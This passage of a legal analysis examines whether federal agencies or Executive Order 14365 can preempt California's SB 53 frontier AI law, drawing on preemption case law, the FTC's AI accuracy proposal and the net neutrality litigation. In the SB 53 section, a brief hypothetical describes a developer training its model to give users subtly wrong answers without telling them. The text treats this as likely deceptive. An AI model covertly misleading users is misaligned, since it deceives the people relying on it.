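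### Would a federal refusal displace SB 53?

These rulings suggest that a company relying on implied preemption has to show four things. The agency must have made a decision, and the decision must have had the force of law. It must have meant that nobody should regulate, not only that the agency would not do so now. Finally, the state law must obstruct that decision.

Suppose Congress authorized the Commerce Department to require frontier developers to report safety incidents, and the department never did. If the department had not taken up the subject, California's reporting rule would survive for the same reason as Washington's tug rule. If the Secretary announced in a speech that reporting was a bad idea, that would be a kind of decision, but it would not have the force of law. A formal order closing a rulemaking would give a developer a stronger argument for preemption, and the outcome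 would depend heavily on the reasons in that order.

Commerce might write that it had too little data, or that a national reporting system would cost more than it was worth. *Sprietsma* and *Williamson* suggest that neither reason would bar California from reaching a different conclusion. But Commerce might instead write that any central collection of incident reports would attract foreign spies, so developers should keep the details to themselves. California would then be creating the collection that Commerce wanted to prevent, which would look much more like *Geier*.

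Five of the six cases concerned lawsuits over injuries, whereas SB 53 is a statute that the attorney general enforces. That difference could hurt a state if Congress also wrote an express preemption clause. In *Sprietsma*, the Court read the boating statute's clause as covering state safety regulations but not ordinary injury lawsuits, partly because the same statute preserved common-law liability. A similar clause for AI could displace SB 53 while leaving an injured person free to sue the developer.

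### What *Monsanto v. Durnell* changes

The Supreme Court returned to agency decisions against a safety measure in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026. John Durnell had sprayed Roundup, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury found that Monsanto should have warned of a cancer risk and awarded him $1.25 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly approved Roundup's label without such a warning. Seven justices held that federal pesticide law preempted Durnell's claim. Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch, as Hjelmaas recounts in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

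The pesticide statute forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The parties disputed whether federal law required Roundup's label to omit a cancer warning or merely didn't require the label to include one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law required the omission, because a manufacturer that departs from the approved label risks civil and criminal penalties. Monsanto therefore had to sell Roundup without the warning that the jury thought it should have had.

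This makes an agency's decision against a safety measure more powerful under statutes of the same kind. In *Geier* and *Williamson*, the Court had to work out why federal officials had left manufacturers a choice. In *Durnell*, the Court relied mainly on the express clause, and it did not matter whether the EPA had meant to stop states from demanding more. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products whose statutes have similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

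*Durnell* gives an AI developer little basis for claiming preemption today, because no federal agency approves safety frameworks or transparency reports, and no statute bars states from adding to them. The ruling also does not turn every agency's refusal to regulate into a federal requirement. The Coast Guard's decision in *Sprietsma* left manufacturers free to sell engines with propeller guards, whereas Monsanto could not add a cancer warning on its own.

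The ruling does matter for anyone drafting a federal AI statute. Suppose Congress required developers to get federal approval for their safety frameworks, made it illegal to depart from the approved text, and barred state requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. If the agency then approved a framework that did not mention risks from internal use, California might be unable to require the developer to add them, even if the agency never declared that internal use should go unregulated.

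### The FTC's theory that state laws force deception

The nearest thing to an agency decision against state AI laws came six days after *Durnell*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Executive Order 14365 had directed the agency to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs." The FTC (2026) announced that the commissioners had voted 2-0 to seek comments. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and the comment period closed on July 31. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

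The theory rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that AI companies tell consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best and most accurate answers to users' questions, and that consumers reasonably believe this. On this view, a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal is deceiving consumers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that ordinary hallucinations, false answers caused by a model's technical limits, do not by themselves count as deception under this theory. The FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices, such as training a model to distort its factual answers to correct "historical injustices."

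Under the FTC's proposal, obeying a state law would be no defense for deceiving consumers, because "a company's motives for deceiving consumers are irrelevant" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC acknowledges that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

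The FTC's proposal is hardly a decision to leave AI unregulated, because to displace a state rule, the agency had to claim that a federal rule already existed. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) observes that the proposal ends up asserting broad federal authority over AI companies, although the executive order called for a minimal burden on them. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, points out that the same reasoning could cover implied promises about privacy, data security or hidden advertising.

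The FTC's main example is Colorado, whose original AI act imposed broad duties on companies to prevent discriminatory outcomes, including unintended ones. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the act, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* reports that the FTC objects to both versions because a developer could be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, and might alter the product's outputs to avoid that risk.

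The FTC's claim is about incentives, since the agency does not identify any provision that requires a company to falsify an answer. According to a joint comment on the proposal by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), the revised act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. Developers must document their tools, and the companies using them must notify the people affected. The liability provision divides fault in lawsuits under existing state discrimination law, and a developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A company might still respond by changing its product, but it could also test the product better or decline to sell it for risky uses.

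### How a company could obey both laws

The FTC's proposal would also let a company avoid deceiving consumers by telling them truthfully what its model is designed to do. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. So if a Colorado company adjusted a hiring tool to reduce discriminatory outcomes and told the employers who use it, the company would comply with the state law without misleading anyone.

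As Moriarty explains, this means the FTC can't claim that obeying both laws is impossible, so it must rely on obstacle preemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty also notes that the FTC worded the proposal carefully, stating that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme but never asserting that any particular state law does. When it announced the proposal, the FTC went a little further and said Colorado's act appears to "coerce" companies into altering outputs.

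Arnold & Porter suggest a better argument for the FTC, that a law like Colorado's might make hidden distortion more likely because it presses developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This is possible, but the same argument would apply to almost any state law about a product, since such laws give manufacturers a reason to change the product and some will describe the change badly. The FTC could sue those manufacturers under Section 5 while the state law stayed in force. Older case law also favors the states. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), which the technology policy group wrote before the FTC released its proposal, quotes a long-standing rule that state laws on deceptive practices remain valid unless they cannot coexist with the federal law.

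### Objections to the proposal

Most critics begin by objecting that the document is only a policy statement. Public Knowledge and its co-signers argue that the FTC can use a policy statement to tell the public how it expects to enforce the law, but not to create legal duties or preempt state law. They agree that obeying state law is no defense to a violation of federal law, and that the FTC may test its theory by suing a company, but a judge would then decide what Section 5 means. They cite a 2010 ruling in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against Comcast because the Federal Communications Commission had relied on a policy statement instead of a statutory duty. Under *Wyeth* and *Albrecht*, too, the FTC's proposal would not preempt state law even if the agency made it final, because it would lack legal force.

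The same groups argue that a binding FTC regulation would also fail, because Congress never gave the agency power to set national standards for AI outputs. They are probably right about a general accuracy standard, but their argument is less clear for a narrow rule against one deceptive practice, since Congress has authorized the FTC to define such practices. If a state required that practice, the FTC could plausibly argue that the state law conflicted with its rule. The only preemption case the proposal cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), does not resolve the question of the FTC's authority. The Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the securities of gas pipeline companies because a federal statute gave federal officials comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas rates and facilities. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices in almost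 every industry.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, disputes that consumers are deceived. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. A lender that adjusts its software to comply with those laws is therefore doing what its customers expect. EPIC adds that discriminatory software can itself violate Section 5. It cites the FTC's own case against Rite Aid, in which the agency found that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had harmed women and people of color in particular.

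The FTC objects to steering a model without telling anyone, so EPIC overstates the proposal when it says the FTC treats compliance with state law as deceptive. But EPIC's point about users' expectations is a serious problem for the FTC's theory. If users already assume that a hiring tool follows discrimination law, a developer that makes it do so has nothing surprising to disclose.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects mainly on free speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The joint comment that the EFF signed compares the proposal to a federal agency requiring newspapers either to report in a way the agency considers accurate or to carry a disclaimer about their ideology. It also argues that accuracy has no clear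 meaning for a chatbot as a whole. A medical classifier either identifies a tumor correctly or it doesn't, but a chatbot can answer most questions in many acceptable ways. This also matters for preemption, because a court would have to decide what the accurate answer is before it could find that a state law forces a model away from it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's concern that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but urges the agency to take a restrained view of its own authority under Section 5.

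### Applying the theory to SB 53

SB 53 is a harder target for the FTC than Colorado's act because it regulates what developers tell the public and the state, not how models answer questions. Public Knowledge and its co-signers write that transparency laws in general require companies to provide additional accurate information. SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which the FTC wants to prevent too. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

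The statute lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. An opponent might cite this, but developers must describe and justify the redactions in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Incident reports go to the state, not consumers, so keeping them confidential doesn't mislead anyone about a product.

The FTC would have to argue that SB 53 pushes developers to alter their models, as it argues about Colorado's law. That argument is not absurd. A large developer might commit, in the safety framework that SB 53 makes binding, to having its model refuse detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. A biologist with a legitimate question would then get a less useful answer than the model could have given. But the developer would have chosen and published that precaution itself, and the biologist could see that the model had refused.

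The FTC's theory would apply more naturally if a developer trained its model to give subtly wrong answers to suspicious questions without telling users, which could well be deceptive. California does not require this and would accept an open refusal instead, so the FTC could sue the developer over the false answers without displacing any part of SB 53. If the FTC considered a published framework too obscure to inform ordinary users, the developer could add a notice to the chatbot, which SB 53 does not forbid.

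## When an agency gives up a field: internet telephony and net neutrality

An agency can go further than declining to write a rule by concluding that an activity lies outside its powers and then trying to stop states from regulating it too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, did this with broadband in 2018. The lawsuits that followed are the closest parallel to a federal agency announcing that it will not regulate frontier AI and that California may not either.

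### An agency can preempt only within its own powers

The governing case is about telephone accounting. In 1980 and 1981 the FCC changed how telephone companies recorded depreciation, the loss of value in equipment as it ages. Companies recover depreciation through the rates they charge, and some states depreciated equipment more slowly when they set rates for local calls. In 1983 the FCC ruled that its methods displaced the states' methods, partly because the slower ones would frustrate its policy of promoting competition. The companies said their depreciation shortfalls had already reached as much as $26 billion.

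The states won, five votes to two, at the Supreme Court in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). The Communications Act of 1934 denies the FCC jurisdiction over communication within a state, and Justice Brennan refused to consider whether the federal policy was wise. An agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some, he wrote, so it cannot preempt state law merely because doing so would advance its policy. Brennan added that the Court might have read the FCC's general mandate broadly if the Act had not contained that express limit.

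### Internet telephony in the Eighth Circuit

Congress amended the Act in 1996 to separate two kinds of service. A telecommunications service carries customers' information unchanged for a fee. Companies that offer one are common carriers under Title II, which requires them to charge reasonable rates and serve customers without unjust discrimination. An information service lets customers generate, store, transform or retrieve information. It falls under Title I, which gives the FCC almost no regulatory power.

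Internet phone calls do not fit neatly into either category. When Minnesota tried to apply its telephone rules to Vonage, an early internet phone company, the FCC preempted them because it saw no practical way to separate Vonage's in-state calls from its interstate ones. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld that order in *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007). The court also remarked that any state regulation of an information service "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation."

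The Eighth Circuit based its decision in *Charter Advanced Services (MN), LLC v. Lange* (2018) on that remark. Charter had moved its internet phone customers to a new affiliate to reduce its obligations under state law, and Minnesota's utility regulators ruled against it. Two of the three judges held that Charter sold an information service, because its equipment converted calls between the internet's format and the older telephone format. They then quoted the sentence from 2007 and found Minnesota's rules preempted, without asking what gave the federal policy its legal force. The FCC had never placed such services in the unregulated category. It had avoided the question for more than a decade, and told the court that it still had not decided. Judge Grasz, in dissent, objected that a telephone company could now shed its obligations by moving a converter box inside its customers' homes.

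Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, read the decision as confirming that states may not regulate information services at all. According to Kelley Drye's *Finally Naming the Duck?*, Pai later cited the decision to support a Justice Department lawsuit against California's net neutrality law.

### Justice Thomas's objection

Minnesota asked the Supreme Court to review the Charter decision, and the Court declined in October 2019. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the denial because the state had not clearly challenged the theory behind the ruling. But Thomas (2019) questioned that theory in his concurrence in *Lipschultz v. Charter Advanced Services*. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal "Laws", and Thomas doubted that a federal policy, "let alone a policy of nonregulation", is a law.

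Thomas's first reason was that an agency's action normally has legal effect only if it completes the agency's decision-making and settles somebody's rights or obligations, and a continuing policy of leaving a service alone probably does neither. The second was that even a completed action can preempt state law only through standards that appear in a statute's text or necessarily follow from it, because only the text has passed both houses of Congress and gone to the President. Otherwise the executive branch could make law "by declining to act."

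*FCC's "Final Agency Action" to Restore Internet Freedom Preempts State Net Neutrality*, Cooper's post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that the FCC's 2018 broadband order was a final agency action and therefore preempts conflicting state laws. Cooper has a fair point about finality, since the FCC adopted the order after publishing a proposal and taking public comments on it. But finality answers only the first of Thomas's reasons. Thomas's opinion binds no court, although the majority in *Garcia* relied on a similar principle a few months later when it refused to give federal officers' preferences the force of law.

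### Net neutrality and the lost power to preempt

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC had imposed net neutrality rules by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. In the 2018 order, the agency reclassified broadband as an information service and repealed the rules. It also declared that states could not impose any requirement it had repealed or decided not to impose, or any stricter requirement. At oral argument, the FCC's lawyer confirmed that this declaration went beyond ordinary conflict preemption.

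The D.C. Circuit's *Mozilla v. FCC*, decided three weeks before Thomas's opinion, upheld the reclassification but struck down the blanket preemption. Reclassification had taken broadband out of Title II, and the other two titles that give the FCC regulatory power, which cover radio and cable, did not apply. The FCC also has "ancillary" authority to take steps that help it carry out its duties, but only duties under one of those three titles.

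The FCC relied instead on the federal policy of nonregulation, citing a 1996 provision that makes it the policy of the United States to preserve a free market for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation." The judges held that this provision delegates no power to anyone, though its wording seems to support preemption about as directly as a statement of policy could. The FCC itself had acknowledged elsewhere that the provision delegates no power.

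Title II lets the FCC deregulate and bind the states at the same time. The FCC may decide not to apply some of Title II's requirements to a telecommunications carrier (the Act calls this forbearance), and states may not then enforce those requirements. The FCC could have used forbearance to block some state broadband rules, but it lost that option when it removed broadband from Title II.

Judge Williams, who dissented on preemption, found the result perverse. In passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Williams wrote that the majority had let the FCC free the internet from Title II but not "give its decision any effect in the real world", because the most intrusive state could now set the rules. This is a serious practical objection, and supporters of a single national AI policy raise much the same one. The majority answered that the FCC should take the complaint to Congress.

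The D.C. Circuit had left open whether the 2018 order could still preempt a particular state law through ordinary conflict preemption. Industry groups made that argument in two other circuits and lost both times. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's net neutrality law, which had restored much of what the FCC repealed. In *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected the challenge to a law requiring internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for no more than $15 a month, or a faster one for no more than $20.

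The providers' best precedent was *Ray*, the oil tanker case, in which the Coast Guard's decision not to regulate had barred a state rule. Two of the three judges in New York answered that such a decision preempts state law only when the agency has power over the subject. They quoted an earlier ruling on the "vital difference between a refusal to use granted power" and an attempt to stop others from regulating where the agency has no ordinary jurisdiction. The providers replied that the FCC had used a granted power when it chose how to classify broadband, and had done so precisely to prevent this type of regulation. The judges agreed that the FCC could choose either category, but held that it could not choose one and keep the powers attached to the other.

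The Second Circuit also rejected field preemption, partly because of how states had regulated cable television. Many states controlled cable prices when cable was a lightly regulated Title I service, and in 1970 the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that let Nevada do so. The Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision in December 2024 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James*, 2024).

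### The Sixth Circuit ruling and the end of Chevron deference

The *Mozilla* and New York decisions both accepted the FCC's classification of broadband under *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That deference had allowed the FCC to change the classification repeatedly, and in April 2024 it moved broadband back into Title II. In June the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Applying *Loper Bright*, the Sixth Circuit set aside the FCC's new rules on January 2, 2025. It held that broadband providers offer an information service and that the FCC therefore cannot impose net neutrality on them through Title II.

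By defeating federal net neutrality, the providers also strengthened the states' position under the reasoning of the Second and Ninth Circuits. If the FCC has no power to regulate broadband as a common carrier service, it cannot choose to withhold that regulation, and it has no basis for displacing California's law.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling does give opponents of state regulation one new argument. The court read the statute to require light regulation of broadband, rather than leaving that choice to the FCC, so opponents could argue that Congress decided to leave information services unregulated. That partly answers Thomas's second objection. But exempting a service from federal common carrier duties does not clearly exempt it from state law, and *Isla Petroleum* requires Congress to be clear when it wants nobody to regulate. The Second Circuit quoted *Isla Petroleum* on this point and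 found no such decision in the Communications Act.

The Eighth Circuit's decision still stands, so the appeals courts remain divided over information services. Its reasoning looks weaker than that of the other circuits because it did not address *Louisiana*'s rule about the limits of an agency's power. It also does not bind federal judges in the states with frontier AI laws, since California is in the Ninth Circuit, New York in the Second and Illinois in the Seventh. An FCC order could still end up before the Eighth Circuit, because when opponents challenge an order in several circuits at once, a lottery assigns the case, as it did when the net neutrality rules went to the Sixth.

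### The FCC's proceeding on AI

Executive Order 14365 gave the FCC a task much like the one it attempted in 2018. The order (White House, 2025) directs the chairman to open a proceeding on a possible federal reporting and disclosure rule for AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC has 90 days to do so after the Commerce Department publishes its list of burdensome state AI laws. Chairman Brendan Carr said the day after the order was signed that the FCC would comply, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). Carr later told Congress that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

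The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) reviews the year's preemption efforts. It covers the executive order, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposal, but no FCC proceeding on AI disclosure.

The FCC had raised the subject earlier, in a September 2025 notice of inquiry, which asks for comments and creates no rule. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* reports that a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general responded on December 17 that the FCC lacks authority to preempt state AI laws.

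To claim authority over companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, the FCC would have to find a provision of the Communications Act that covers them. Title II is a poor fit because a telecommunications service transmits the user's information without changing it, whereas a chatbot generates a new response. The titles on radio and cable fit no better. The FCC does have power over some uses of AI. In 2024, it ruled that the federal limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, but that ruling governs the people who place the calls rather than the companies that train the models.

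Section 253 of the Act expressly authorizes the FCC to preempt state laws, but only those that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. A state law that forced a phone company to switch off the software routing its calls might qualify. SB 53, which requires AI developers to report thefts of model weights that result in injury, does not stop anyone from offering phone service. The attorneys general made this argument about a range of state AI laws, writing that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Section 253 also preserves competitively neutral state requirements that protect public safety.

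The FCC could also rely on a provision that directs it to encourage the spread of broadband. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld disclosure rules for broadband providers on that basis, and the rules envisioned in the executive order would also require disclosure. The FCC could argue that people will buy more broadband if they trust the AI systems they reach through it. By that logic, though, it could regulate almost any business with a website. Before *Loper Bright*, a court might have deferred to such a reading, since the Supreme Court had held in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) that deference extended even to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. A judge would now interpret the provision independently.

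A developer might do better to rely on the Charter decision without involving the FCC. The statutory definition of an information service lists "generating" information as the first capability, and an online chatbot does that. The developer could argue that if every state regulation of an information service conflicts with federal policy, then SB 53 does too.

This argument would also exempt online banks and shops from state law, since they too process information over telecommunications lines, and nobody thinks they are exempt. Courts have let Maine restrict what broadband providers do with customers' personal data and let New York police those providers' advertising. Moreover, the Charter case concerned telephone regulation of a service sold to the public, whereas much of SB 53 concerns what a developer does before it offers any service, such as how it secures model weights and assesses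 the risks of models it uses only internally.

An FCC standard could still affect developers if California chose to designate it under SB 53 as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rules. California could make that choice even if the FCC had no power to preempt state law.

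## Whether a president can displace state law by order, lawsuit or funding condition

President Trump gave the FTC and the FCC their AI assignments in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on December 11, 2025. He argues in the order that American companies are racing foreign adversaries, that fifty sets of state rules slow them down, and that some states force ideological bias into AI models. The order directs federal officials to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress creates a national standard.

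The order directs only those officials. It neither requires California to stop enforcing SB 53 nor permits developers to ignore the law.

### The order part by part

Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, reviewed the order's progress for the Washington Legal Foundation on June 22 (WLF, 2026). By then the Justice Department had met its deadline, but the other agencies with fixed dates had missed theirs.

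| Part of the order | Instruction | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3 | Attorney General creates an AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Section 4 | Commerce publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in June, with no sign of it since |
| Section 5(a) | Commerce issues a notice tying broadband money to state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unreleased in late September, with no sign of it since |
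| Section 5(b) | All agencies consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None | The order requires no public result |
| Section 6 | FCC opens a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | No proceeding apparent |
| Section 7 | FTC explains when its statute preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft on July 1, no final version apparent |
| Section 8 | White House advisers recommend legislation | None | Framework released in March |

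Trump told the task force, a team of lawyers, to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with the federal policy on AI. The Attorney General could already sue states before the order, which created no new legal claim. A judge cannot strike down a state law for being inconsistent with that policy, so the government has to prove a recognized violation, such as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce or a conflict with an existing federal regulation.

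Commerce's list would be an opinion, and California could still enforce any law on it. The list matters more within the federal government, where it would identify targets for the task force, determine which states lose broadband money and start the FCC's 90-day deadline. Commerce's delay has therefore held up much of the rest of the order.

The instructions for the list could cover frontier safety laws. Commerce must include any state law that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements. A challenge to SB 53 on that ground would be a free speech claim and would not depend on preemption. xAI is already making such a claim against AB 2013, California's training data transparency law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a district court refused to block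 AB 2013 for now, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

Section 8 calls for a recommendation to Congress, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. Trump excluded lawful state measures on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI from the proposed preemption, but he did not exclude frontier safety measures. Jung thinks the administration has since shifted its attention to Congress, and approves of the shift because only Congress can preempt state law broadly.

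### Why an order alone preempts nothing

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills before a strike could shut them down. Six justices held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the President's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," and found that neither authorized the seizure.

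The Supreme Court applied the same rule to a conflict with state law in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the claim too late under state rules. The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. It held that the treaties bound the United States internationally, but Congress had never made the international court's judgments enforceable in American courts, and Bush could not do so by memorandum.

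Trump's order has less legal support than Bush's memorandum, with which Bush was trying to carry out a treaty obligation. Trump's order opens with a general reference to the Constitution and federal law, and cites no statute that lets the President set aside state AI laws.

A state's lawyers might add Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown*, which later courts have relied on more than Black's opinion. Jackson considered presidential power weakest where the President acts against the will of Congress, and the Senate's 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws looks like evidence of that will. Jackson had stronger evidence, because Congress had passed a labor statute in 1947 that dealt with the kind of strike at issue in *Youngstown* by other means, after rejecting an amendment to allow seizures. Congress has passed nothing similar on frontier AI. States don't need this argument,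 however, since the President would still need some independent constitutional power even if Congress had expressed no view.

Executive orders sometimes displace state law. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an order on labor relations within the federal workforce could override state libel law. But a statute authorized rules for that workforce, and the President runs it, whereas he does not run private companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

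A separate 2026 order, on voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, does not free developers from state law either. Because developers may decline a review, the order gives them no federal duty that could conflict with a state one, and a developer that accepts can still send California its incident reports. SB 53's own exception for federal contracts is more likely to limit what California can require. If a review agreement were a contract and forbade the developer to disclose the reviewers' findings, California might have to excuse the developer from publishing them.

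### The foreign-affairs exception and national security

Presidents have some power over state law through their authority to conduct foreign relations. The leading case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), also involved a California disclosure law. The state required insurers to reveal the policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany on a compensation fund of 10 billion marks and favored voluntary settlement through an international commission. Five justices held that California's law interfered with this policy, even though the agreement with Germany contained no preemption clause.

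The administration could argue that AI is at least as much a matter of foreign policy as old insurance claims. Trump's order describes a race with adversaries, and a badly handled report on stolen model weights could help a hostile government. These concerns are reasonable, but they do not fit *Garamendi* well, because Clinton had negotiated agreements with foreign governments and Executive Order 14365 does not rest on one. In *Medellín*, the Court described the earlier cases as a narrow group, supported by a long practice of settling private claims through such agreements, which Congress knew about.

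The state's interest also differs. The *Garamendi* majority thought California had a weak interest in insurance policies sold in Europe half a century earlier, whereas SB 53 concerns deaths and injuries that Californians might suffer. And the executive branch tends to lose when it relies only on a policy. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld a California method of taxing multinational companies despite objections from foreign governments and federal officials, because executive statements without the force of law could not invalidate it.

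A developer would have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and reads the exception more broadly. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the court struck down a state law that helped heirs of Armenian genocide victims sue insurers, without finding a conflict with any executive agreement. But it did so only after concluding that California was not really addressing a traditional state responsibility. That conclusion would be much harder to reach about a rule meant to protect residents from mass casualties.

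A future agreement could make *Garamendi* more relevant. Suppose the President agreed with Britain that each country would send all reports of stolen weights through a single secret channel. A developer could argue with some force that a separate report to California would defeat the arrangement. The developer would still have to explain why courts should treat a security agreement like one that settles private claims.

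### Conditions on broadband money

In 2021, Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, with about $42 billion in grants for states. Up to $21 billion remains for purposes other than building networks, such as mapping and helping people get online. Trump's order would deny this "non-deployment" money to states with laws on Commerce's list.

A funding condition would not preempt a state's law, because the state could refuse the money and keep enforcing the law. The condition could still lead a state to stop enforcing its law if it wanted the money badly enough.

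The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, has not told states how they may spend the remaining funds. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that days before the March deadline for the AI notice, NTIA said it needed more time to review comments on possible uses. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told senators in February that the department would spend the money according to the statute. By September, a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for guidance.

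If Commerce issues the notice, a state could first ask whether Congress authorized the condition. Congress holds the power to attach conditions to federal grants, and an agency can impose only those that Congress allows. During the first Trump administration, the Ninth and Seventh Circuits rejected attempts to withhold money from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because no statute authorized the conditions. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, later allowed similar conditions because it read the relevant statutes as authorizing them.

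The BEAD statute lists permitted uses of the money and adds "any use determined necessary" by NTIA to further the program's goals. That wording gives NTIA discretion over what states buy, but it would be a considerable stretch to read it as letting NTIA decide which AI laws a state may have. Trump's order makes states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may not allow it at all.

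Even a condition set by Congress must meet several limits. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities argued that the state had accepted a duty to improve their care when it took a federal grant. The Supreme Court held that Congress must state a condition "unambiguously", so that states know what they are agreeing to, and may not surprise states with new conditions after they accept. States joined BEAD years before Trump's order, under a statute that does not mention AI laws.

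In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court added that a condition must relate to the purpose of the money. Congress could withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because young drunk drivers make highways dangerous. Trump's order seems written to meet this test. It requires Commerce's notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that depend on them. The connection is weak for a law like SB 53, because a rural clinic needs fast internet whether or not an AI developer has to report a safety incident.

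States would have a weaker case arguing that the condition was coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. That money made up more than a tenth of an average state's budget, and Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head." California's main BEAD grant is $1.42 billion, less than half a percent of an annual state budget of more than $300 billion. The highway money in *Dole* was a similarly small share of South Dakota's budget, and the Court thought the state was free to turn it down.

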